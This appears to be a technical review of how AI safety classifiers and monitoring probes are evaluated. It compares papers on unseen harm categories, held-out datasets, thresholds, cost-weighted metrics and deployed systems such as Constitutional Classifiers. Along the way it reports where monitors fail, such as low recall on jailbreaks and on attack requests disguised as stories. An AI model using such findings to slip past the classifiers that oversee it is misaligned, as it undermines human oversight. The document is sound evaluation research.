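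The test works the same way:

1. Take a benchmark's taxonomy and delete half of its categories at random.
2. Give the guard a harmful example and the shortened list.
3. Check whether the guard is right that the harm is on the list or missing from it, and summarise the answers as an F1 score.
4. If the harm is missing, compare the guard's suggested name with the deleted category.

For the last step, Yu and colleagues wrote several synonyms for each category, such as "self-destructive behavior" for self-harm. A language model then measures how close the suggested name is in meaning to each synonym. If *m* is the highest similarity and *a* is the average, the score out of 100 is

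100 · max{(*m* − 0.7)/0.3, (*a* − 0.6)/0.4, 0}.

A name with *m* = 0.79 and *a* = 0.68 scores 30, and a name below both cut-offs scores zero. (The printed formula uses the highest similarity twice, but the explanation next to it describes an average.) When Yu and colleagues showed experts pairs of suggested names, the experts preferred the higher-scoring one more than 80% of the time in every category.

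The table gives results on OpenAI's moderation set, which Yu and colleagues do not name among their training sources. They treat its texts as prompts.

| Model | Category accuracy, full list | F1 for recognising a missing category | Naming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | 27.5% | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 33.9% | 8.9 |
| ProGuard 3B | 78.9% | 39.2% | 28.3 |
| ProGuard 7B | 76.6% | 67.9% | 29.1 |

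The models' ranking by category accuracy is the exact reverse of their ranking by recognition. Gemini is the best at choosing from a complete list, but it tends to choose a wrong category when the right one is missing. It had the highest category accuracy and the lowest recognition score on all four outside taxonomies in the paper. GPT-4o mini was better than Gemini at recognition but worse at naming on all seven test sets.

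These reversals partly reflect training, since ProGuard was trained on incomplete category lists and the other two models only received instructions. ProGuard 7B's recognition scores are also modest, ranging from 56.9% to 67.9%. Random guessing would score about 50% if half of the examples came from deleted categories. ProGuard 7B's naming score averaged 21 out of 100.

This test counts some sensible answers as errors. If the random deletion removes OpenAI's category for threatening hate but leaves the one for hate, a guard that labels a threatening text as hate is marked wrong.

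A bigger limitation is that Yu and colleagues removed categories from the instructions but not from the training data. ProGuard had trained on examples from its whole taxonomy, and three of the four outside benchmarks had supplied some of them. OpenAI's moderation set had not, but it covers familiar harms such as hate, violence and self-harm. Yu and colleagues describe the synonyms for outside taxonomies as unseen, but one of them, "psychological manipulation", is also part of the name of a ProGuard subcategory. The test is useful to a deployer who plans to edit the category list, as Llama Guard's users can, but it is weak evidence that a guard would recognise an unfamiliar harm. It also provides little evidence about outputs in particular, because the guard assigns one category to a whole exchange.

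### Categories with new names

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its instructions list 18 harm categories. To see how it handles emerging harms, they tested it on prompts from WildGuardTest, which was not in its training data. In one version of the test, they replaced the 18 categories with WildGuardTest's own.

With its usual list of harm categories, RSafe had an F1 of 0.772, the same as Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma had 0.482, and OpenAI's moderation service had 0.120. With WildGuardTest's list instead, RSafe's F1 rose to 0.823.

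Most of the harms in WildGuardTest are not new to RSafe. Zheng and colleagues discuss two prompts whose categories they say are missing from RSafe's usual list. One asks for Superman's home address and belongs to "private information (individual)", and the other asks for quotations that deny climate change and belongs to "false or misleading information". But the usual list covers both categories under different names, "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information) and "Misinformation & Manipulation". Other WildGuardTest categories that appear in RSafe's reasoning about the two prompts, including copyright, violence, sexual content and fraud, also have counterparts in the list. Cyberattacks are the clearest exception.

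The labelling rules may be newer to RSafe than the harms are. WildGuardTest labels a question about where a fictional character lives as a privacy violation, though many people would not consider it one. With its usual list, RSafe reasoned that this prompt broke no rule, yet the paper prints its verdict as "unsafe". Unless that is a misprint, the F1 score counts the prompt as a harm that RSafe detected, even though its reasoning identified none.

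The gain from the new list also has a cost that F1 hides. Zheng and colleagues publish accuracy, F1 and class counts for the two parts of the test set, adversarial and ordinary prompts. Together these figures imply the following error rates:

| Category list | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the test set | F1 if 1% of prompts are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSafe's usual list | 66% | 3.5% | 0.77 | 0.25 |
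| WildGuardTest's list | 76% | 6.5% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The new list catches more harmful prompts than the old one but nearly doubles the rate of false alarms. It performs better overall on the test set, where 44% of prompts are harmful. If the error rates stayed the same in traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful, the new list would have a precision of about 10%, compared with about 16% for the old list, and a lower F1.

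### Taxonomies with new rules

In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the gaming platform Roblox tested guards on outputs. Roblox's policy has 25 categories. Some are familiar harms such as hate speech, and others are platform rules, such as bans on spam and on directing users to other sites. The test set, RobloxGuard-Eval, contains 2,872 prompts with responses. Three policy experts labelled each response, and two of them had to agree on a label. The 23 labels consist of 22 violations and "None".

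The team trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on about 384,000 examples and says it can generalise to taxonomies it has not seen. The table compares its F1 score for separating safe from harmful content with those of other guards, including BingoGuard and NemoGuard.

| Guard | RobloxGuard-Eval (responses) | OpenAI's moderation set (prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 70.4% |
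| ShieldGemma | 55.5% | 82.1% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% | 77.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% | 77.0% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% | 72.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% | 79.4% |
| Roblox Guard without synthetic data | 20.3% | 49.2% |

The score of 79.6% is for a taxonomy that the guard's training data covered. The team produced nearly half of the training examples by giving a language model the Roblox policy and asking it for prompts that would test each category. Without those synthetic examples, the guard scored 20.3%, about as badly as most of its competitors. OpenAI's taxonomy is a fairer test of generalisation because none of the named training sources uses it. Roblox Guard scored lowest of the seven complete guards on that taxonomy.

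The guard learned more from the synthetic data than how to recognize new categories, so the fall from 79.6% to 20.3% can't be attributed to new categories alone. Without that data, its F1 on OpenAI's moderation set also fell by 21 points, even though the public training data already covered harms such as hate and violence.

New categories can't fully explain Llama Guard 3's score either. If the F1 is for the harmful class, as is usual, a score of 3.5% means it caught at most 51 of the 892 violations. The test set contains 398 responses about illegal goods, sexual or romantic content, terrorism and hate, so the guard must have missed most of these too. Roblox's rules are probably stricter than the ones Llama Guard 3 learned. Hu's explanation for the misses in *Safety-Flag*, that some harms lie outside a guard's documented coverage, would explain only part of this result.

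Performance on the rarest violations also barely affects the overall F1. Eight of the 22 categories have fewer than ten examples each, 33 in total. If Roblox Guard went from catching all 33 to missing them all, its F1 would fall by only two or three points. Results by category would show the failure, but recall based on one to eight responses would be too noisy to rank guards. Reporting the eight categories as a group would be more useful.

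New harm categories can also come from the labelling itself. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 34,248 prompts and exchanges with 12 core harm categories. When a harm fitted none of them, annotators could choose "Other" and describe it in their own words. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. The expanded list would cover the hypothetical harm of coaching someone to isolate a partner.

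The share of harmful texts that annotators label "Other" is a direct estimate of how much a taxonomy misses, and measuring it doesn't require a guard. It does require people to read a sample of the texts. If a harm appears in 200 of 100,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two examples.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues found that their guard was better at telling safe from unsafe text when its instructions included the nine finer categories. They attribute this to harms in WildGuard, one of their benchmarks, that the core categories don't cover, such as phishing, malware and unauthorised advice. They also mention privacy, but that is a core category. The explanation is plausible, but a longer list may also make a guard flag more text of every kind, as it seems to have done with RSafe. Label quality also limits what the response scores can show, because annotators judged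 whole conversations, and three language models then decided whether the response was harmful in those found unsafe.

### Holding back a whole dataset

Developers usually test a classifier on examples from the same datasets it was trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results. He combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" includes direct requests for harmful content and several kinds of prompt that try to manipulate an AI system. His classifiers are probes, simple models that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a prompt.

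One study first used ordinary cross-validation, dividing all the prompts into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. It then left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. For four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

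Part of the problem is that many of the datasets in these benchmarks contain only one class. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were like this, with six entirely malicious and five entirely benign. In such a dataset, anything that reveals the source also reveals the label. For example, one of the benign datasets consists of office emails from Enron, and a classifier can label them correctly by learning to recognise their look rather than by detecting harm. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of a test sample of these emails when other Enron emails were in the training data, and 17.4% of a larger sample when they were not.

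A prompt's dataset is easy to recognise. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. AUROC can't be computed within a dataset that has only one class, so Fomin pooled the prompts. Many of the comparisons are therefore between a malicious prompt from one dataset and a benign prompt from another, and a high AUROC in cross-validation may partly measure how well the probe tells datasets apart.

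Fomin argues that single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes when he left them out of training. Adding a sixth, which is 95% malicious, raised the average drop to 41.1 points. The problem therefore extends to mixed datasets, but the single-class datasets were apparently still in the training data, so the probe could have learned misleading cues from them.

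Direct attempts to remove such cues had little effect. Fomin found 14 features whose influence depended heavily on particular datasets, but deleting them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, so he does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Another of his experiments comes closer to a truly unseen category. Instead of one dataset, he left out every dataset in a category:

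| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for harmful content | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For direct requests, accuracy equals recall because all the prompts are malicious. Recall fell by 26.5 points when no similar dataset remained in training. Fomin points out that the two datasets in this category closely resemble each other, so leaving out only one had kept much of the category in the training data. For jailbreaks and indirect injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails), removing the rest of the category made almost no difference. A test on a new dataset can therefore be a poor guide to performance on a new category, and the size of the error varies by category.

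Detection rates can differ even more between datasets within a category. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of the requests in one direct-request dataset and 42.8% in the other. Testing on only one of them could mislead a developer about how well the probe detects direct requests.

### What was new in each test

The table compares the tests by what was new to the classifier.

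| Test | New dataset | New labelling rules | Harm absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, own taxonomy | No | No | No, only from the list |
| Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's taxonomy | Yes | Yes | No, only from the list |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Nandwana and colleagues, full guard | Yes | No | No |
| Nandwana and colleagues, no synthetic data | Yes | Yes | For some categories |
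| Fomin, one dataset left out | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Fomin, one category left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these tests makes the harm new while keeping everything else the same. Even Fomin's 26.5-point drop has more than one possible cause, because removing the second dataset also removed its style and labelling rules from the training data.

A cleaner experiment would use a single dataset with category labels, such as AEGIS2.0:

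1. Train a guard on the full training set.
2. Train a copy without any text that carries one chosen label, say self-harm, including texts that also carry other labels.
3. Give both guards the same self-harm test texts and the same benign ones.
4. Compare the shares that each guard flags.

Both guards would face the same style and rules, so the difference in recall would mostly measure the effect of leaving the category out of training. The developer would have to add other harmful texts to the copy's training set. Otherwise, the copy might flag less because it had seen fewer harmful examples.

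Such a test would probably still overestimate how well a classifier detects new harms. A guard built on a general language model was originally trained on text about self-harm, hate and fraud, even if its developers leave those categories out of later training. That original data would contain no descriptions of a harm that nobody has described. Researchers also tend to withhold categories with clear definitions and plenty of examples, and a new harm may have neither.

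### Whether the metrics agree

None of these papers compares separate category scores, a confusion matrix and a single average on the same unseen data. Yu and colleagues come close by reporting accuracy, recognition and naming, which rank their models in different orders, but the accuracy figures come from complete lists.

In Fomin's results on left-out datasets, Gemma 3 27B has a slightly higher AUROC than Llama 3.1 8B (0.920 against 0.912) but lower accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Gemma's accuracy is 68.3% or 76.2%, depending on which features the probe uses, compared with 81.8% for Llama. This is probably because a threshold suited to the training datasets doesn't suit the new one. For Llama, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised Llama's F1 on the pooled data from 0.793 to 0.848, but a deployer could not have chosen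 0.01 in advance, because that requires labels for the new data.

*ExpGuard* avoids the choice of threshold by comparing guards at the same false-positive rate in specialised domains. Fomin made a similar comparison at a false-positive rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of direct requests for harmful content, and his probe caught 63.9%. On jailbreaks, Llama Guard 3 caught only 28.9%, and the probe caught 55.6%. The mix of prompts therefore determines which of the two has the higher average.

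Papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same test set, even when they use the same metric. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 48.2% for ShieldGemma on the WildGuard prompts, Yu and colleagues report 68.1%, and Nandwana and colleagues, who list the model as 7B instead of 9B, report 88.1%. Part of the difference may come from how they calculate F1. Weighted F1 over the safe and harmful classes would turn the 48.2% into about 65%. The same calculation turns Zheng and colleagues' 47.5% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat into about 92%, which almost matches the 91.6% that Yu and colleagues report. The formula can't account for ShieldGemma's 88.1%, which may come from different instructions or a different threshold.

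## Which decision the number has to serve

Much of the disagreement over metrics arises because people have different decisions to make, and a metric that works well for one decision can be useless for another. A buyer has to choose a classifier, an engineer has to set its threshold, a review team has to choose which flagged texts to read, and someone has to notice if the classifier gets worse after launch.

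### The cost of misses and false alarms

Suppose that a classifier only decides whether to flag an output. It reads *N* outputs, of which a share *π* is harmful, with a miss rate *m* and a false-positive rate *f*. If each miss costs *C*ₘ and each false alarm costs *C*ₐ, then

expected cost = *N* · [*π* · *m* · *C*ₘ + (1 − *π*) · *f* · *C*ₐ].

Here are results for two invented classifiers on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful and on 100,000 outputs of which 1% are harmful. Classifier X has the same error rates that the running example has in traffic.

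| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy, half-harmful test set | 91.0% | 87.3% |
| Misses in traffic | 150 | 250 |
| False alarms in traffic | 2,970 | 495 |
| Precision in traffic | 22% | 60% |

X wins on the test set. In traffic, Y misses 100 more harmful texts but raises 2,475 fewer false alarms, so Y is cheaper whenever a miss costs less than about 25 false alarms. With *r* for recall, the break-even point at any prevalence is

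*C*ₘ / *C*ₐ = ((1 − *π*) / *π*) · (*f*_X − *f*_Y) / (*r*_X − *r*_Y).

It is about 2 false alarms per miss when 10% of outputs are harmful, and about 250 when 0.1% are.

Every average implies how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, and Y scores higher on it in traffic, by 99.3% to 96.9%. Macro recall gives the harmful and benign classes equal weight, so at 1% prevalence one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. X scores higher on macro recall at every prevalence. A ratio of 99 may be too low for instructions that help someone build a weapon, and it is surely too high for mild insults.

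With several harms, the expected cost becomes *N* · Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ · *R*ᵢⱼ · *C*ᵢⱼ, where *C*ᵢⱼ is the cost of labelling a text of class *i* as class *j*. Calculating this requires the whole confusion matrix. But if the system blocks every flagged text, we only need the share of each harm that passes as benign and the share of benign texts that are flagged.

### Averaging over a range of prevalences

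A deployer can rarely put an exact figure on prevalence. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose a way to average over a plausible range. They developed it for medical predictions, but it applies to any yes-or-no classifier with scores:

1. Fix the cost ratio. It determines the probability above which flagging is worthwhile, *c* = *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ₘ). If a miss costs 25 false alarms, *c* is 1/26, or 3.8%.
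2. Choose the lowest and highest plausible prevalence.
3. At each prevalence in the range, correct the scores for the new class mix, flag everything above *c*, and calculate the net benefit. This is one point for each harmful text caught plus *c*/(1 − *c*) points for each harmless text passed, divided by the number of texts.
4. Average the results, giving equal weight to equal steps in log(*π*/(1 − *π*)). The range from 0.01% to 0.1% then counts about as much as the range from 0.1% to 1%.

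The average has a closed form, a version of log loss that clips the scores to the range that matters, so there is no need to step through the range.

X and Y return only labels, so there are no scores to correct, but the average still works. Over a range from 0.1% to 10%, Y does better if a miss counts for less than about 11 false alarms. This break-even point is well below the 25 found at 1%, even though 1% is close to the middle of the range, because most of the harmful texts are at the high end. If the upper limit is 2% instead, the break-even point rises to 39, so the limits need as much thought as the metric.

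The method keeps the cost ratio fixed. Flores and colleagues list uncertain costs as a limitation, since averaging over them too produces formulas that are hard to compute and interpret. A deployer can instead repeat the calculation with a few different ratios. Over the wider range, Y does better when a miss counts as much as 5 false alarms, and X does better at 25 and 100.

They also show that AUROC is an average of this kind. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, its AUROC equals its accuracy averaged over many prevalences, but the model's own scores determine how much each prevalence counts. Two models can therefore get averages over different class mixes, neither of which anyone chose. (The printed formula halves the average. That must be a slip, because a perfect classifier would then have an AUROC of 0.5.)

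### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A simpler option is to cap the false-positive rate and report recall at that cap. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this for prompts, with caps of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless and even a modest false-positive rate could make a safeguard unusable.

This can rank systems differently from an area under a curve. Here are two invented detectors:

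| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 60% | 30% |
| Recall at a 20% false-positive rate | 80% | 97% |
| AUROC, joining the points with straight lines | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Classifier B has the higher AUROC, but classifier A catches twice as many harmful outputs at the false-positive rate a deployer could tolerate. AUROC barely reflects this advantage because recall at false-positive rates below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the area under the curve.

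Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a similar reversal in real guards. They compared models that reason in words before classifying a text with the same models answering directly. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But in a fine-tuned safety classifier, it cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%, averaged over sets of prompts and responses. Their results for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, can be separated, and these are the ones for responses:

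| Response dataset | Recall at 1%, direct answer | Recall at 1%, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| XSTest | 94.9% | 73.1% |

The likely cause is overconfidence. In one example, a model gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. No threshold can separate such an error from a correct flag. On another task, checking whether source documents support an answer, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised AUROC but lowered recall at false-positive rates under 1%. On one medical dataset for that task, however, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%.

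### Setting the threshold

An engineer who wants a 5% false-positive rate can score a set of benign texts and put the threshold where 5% of them score higher. The threshold depends on which benign texts the engineer uses. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this on detectors that look for jailbreak prompts in a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured false-positive rates on real prompts from ToxicChat. For one detector on four language models, the rates were 11.6%, 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2% instead of the intended 5%.

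With 200 prompts, only ten lie above the threshold, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. Chance can't explain a rate of 27%, so most of the increase must come from the difference between curated and real prompts. Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that a detector with a high AUROC mostly missed some types of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend publishing the false-positive rate on realistic traffic together with recall for each type of attack, and treating AUROC as secondary.

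Another way to set a threshold is to minimise a weighted error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used weights of 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions.

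The weights make the false-alarm rate count ten times as much as the miss rate, but this doesn't make one false alarm ten times worse than one miss, because there are far more ordinary prompts than attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, each miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms on ordinary prompts. If one in a hundred is, the figure is about 10. The same weights therefore give a different trade-off in a service with a different class mix. The weights also determine the ranking. One probe missed only 0.8% of a set of known jailbreaks, the lowest rate in the comparison, but it flagged 44% of long, harmless coding prompts and finished second from last.

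### Choosing among real systems

BELLS-O reports detection, false positives, speed and price separately. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers, 23 of them on outputs. The output set has 1,000 harmful responses in ten categories and 300 benign ones. An uncensored language model wrote all the responses, and a second model paraphrased them because a small Mistral model had scored suspiciously well in an early run on text from a related model. One author checked 200 of the harmful responses.

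The first five systems below had the best detection rates, and none differed significantly from the top one. The speeds and prices are for processing one text at a time.

| System | Detection | False positives | Seconds per text | Dollars per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | 0.950 |
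| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.243 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 | Free |

A buyer who looked only at detection would choose Ministral. Among 100,000 outputs of which 1% are harmful, it would miss 39 harmful outputs and Qwen3Guard would miss 42, but Ministral would also raise about 6,800 false alarms. Qwen3Guard raised none on the 300 benign texts, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or nearly 1,300 false alarms among the same 100,000 outputs. Even at that rate, Ministral would be the better choice only if one miss were worse than about 1,800 false alarms. Qwen3Guard's precision on these outputs could be anywhere from 43% to 100%, so 300 benign texts are too few to predict how much work its flags would create.

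The benign texts in BELLS-O also make Qwen3Guard's strict mode appear to have no drawback, because none of them are borderline. The looser mode, which does not count Controversial text as harmful, is presumably meant to avoid flagging borderline text. A buyer can see that detection falls to 88.8% in this mode, but can't see how much borderline text it avoids flagging.

Results by category matter to a buyer worried about a particular harm. OpenAI's service caught 32% of manipulative responses and Llama Guard 4 caught 53%, compared with 95% for Ministral. These differences are well outside the error of about nine points either way on 100 texts. For self-harm, GPT-5.2 caught 95%, Ministral 94% and Qwen3Guard 91%, and 100 texts are too few to rank those three.

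Waibl and colleagues found that dedicated guards were about five times faster overall than general-purpose models, and that the best of each type detected about as much harm. The ranking changed for jailbreak prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, detected 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style, while GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Waibl and colleagues decline to publish a combined score because it would hide which system suits a given speed limit. Their results support that decision, since a chatbot that has to answer within a fifth of a second can't use GPT-5.2, however well it detects harm.

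### Sending flagged texts to reviewers

When flagged texts go to human reviewers, the limit is usually how much the reviewers can read. In the traffic example, X flags 3,820 texts and Y flags 1,245. A team that can read 1,500 would get through all of Y's flags and find 750 harmful texts. It could read only the 1,500 highest-scoring texts from X, and X's recall of 85% doesn't show how many of those are harmful. The team needs the number of harmful texts in the top 1,500, measured on a realistic class mix.

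A company with a separate team for each harm needs the confusion matrix, because a mislabelled text goes to the wrong team. The invented classifier would send 10 of the 100 self-harm texts in traffic to the violence team and 30 to no team.

Sometimes the reviewer is another model. In one of Kramár and colleagues' designs, a probe that needs little compute passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a larger language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large. A false alarm in such a first stage uses some computing time, so a 5% false-positive rate can be acceptable. If the probe blocked prompts by itself, it would turn away one in twenty harmless requests at that rate.

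### Watching a deployed classifier

After launch, the easiest number to track is the share of outputs flagged, *f* + *π*(*r* − *f*), but it is hard to interpret alone. If X's flag rate rises from 3.8% to 4.6%, harmful outputs may have doubled, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 3.0% to 3.8%. Reading a sample of the flagged texts would show which had happened, because precision would rise from 22% to 37% in the first case and fall to 18% in the second. A drop in recall is much harder to see. If X caught 75% of harmful texts instead of 85%, its flag rate would fall by only 0.1 points.

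An update to the underlying language model can also shift a probe's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tracks the effect by dividing the false-positive rate at the old threshold by the target rate, so a value of 1 means the two match. The problem may not show up in AUROC, because an update that raised every score by the same amount would push more benign texts over the threshold without changing the ranking.

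### How many texts people have to label

Measuring recall in traffic takes a lot of labelling. For a recall *r* measured on *n* harmful outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96 · √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). A recall of 60% measured on 100 harmful outputs has a margin of about 10 points either way, and halving that margin takes 400. For a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to label about 100,000 random outputs to find 100 harmful ones.

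Labelling only the flagged texts takes much less work, but it gives precision and not recall, because any harmful texts the classifier missed are among those nobody read. Reviewers who read all of Y's 1,245 flags would find 750 harmful texts, a precision of 60%. They would find the same 750 whether Y missed 250 harmful texts, for a recall of 75%, or 2,500, for a recall of 23%.

Stratified sampling is a compromise. The developer divides the outputs into groups by score, labels a larger share of the groups where harm is likely, and scales each group's count back up. Here is an invented split of Y's traffic:

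| Group | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful texts found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,245 | 750 | 200 | 120 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 200 | 800 | 40 |
| All others | 94,755 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.8 |

These 2,500 stratified labels would estimate recall with a standard error of about 5 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of nearly 9 points, and it would take about 8,000 randomly sampled labels to match the stratified sample's precision.

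The recall estimate is most sensitive to the last group, where each harmful text found stands for 63 others. If the estimates for the other two groups were exactly right, finding no harmful texts in the last group would give a recall estimate of 79%, finding one would give 74%, and finding two would give 70%. Texts with a new kind of harm are especially likely to fall in this group, because a classifier that wasn't trained on that harm may give them low scores.

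### What developers publish about deployed classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of a classifier that reads a model's answers in context as the model writes them. All four are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper reports the share of production traffic each version would refuse and the number of serious weaknesses that paid testers found. It counts an attack as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

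| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150% |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% |

The last system ran on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and its probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. The paper calls it the most robust of the four, but the evidence for that is thin. Testing found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, whereas the rate for the two-stage system without a probe would predict about 1.7, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the system saves compute is much stronger.

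The refusal rate is useful because it comes from real traffic and limits how high the false alarm rate can be. If the system refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, it can't be wrongly refusing much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones. But the refusal rate combines correct and mistaken refusals, and the main results include neither precision nor recall for traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in 50 would be correct, even with perfect recall. The testers' attempts can't provide either measure for traffic, because they were all deliberate attacks and the count is of successful strategies rather than missed texts.

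A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's earlier system, gives a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, which has much harder science questions. If questions like GPQA's made up 0.1% of traffic, these refusals would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but the chemists asking them would be refused about a quarter of the time. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe, too, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

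Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini, give a more detailed breakdown, but only for prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of plain attack requests and 42.5% of those that another model disguised as stories. A deployer could put these rates into the cost formula with its own class mix, which a refusal rate alone doesn't allow.

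Outsiders have little chance of filling in the missing figures for Anthropic's system. Waibl and colleagues left such classifiers out of BELLS-O because the developers run them only around their own models and don't offer them as separate products.
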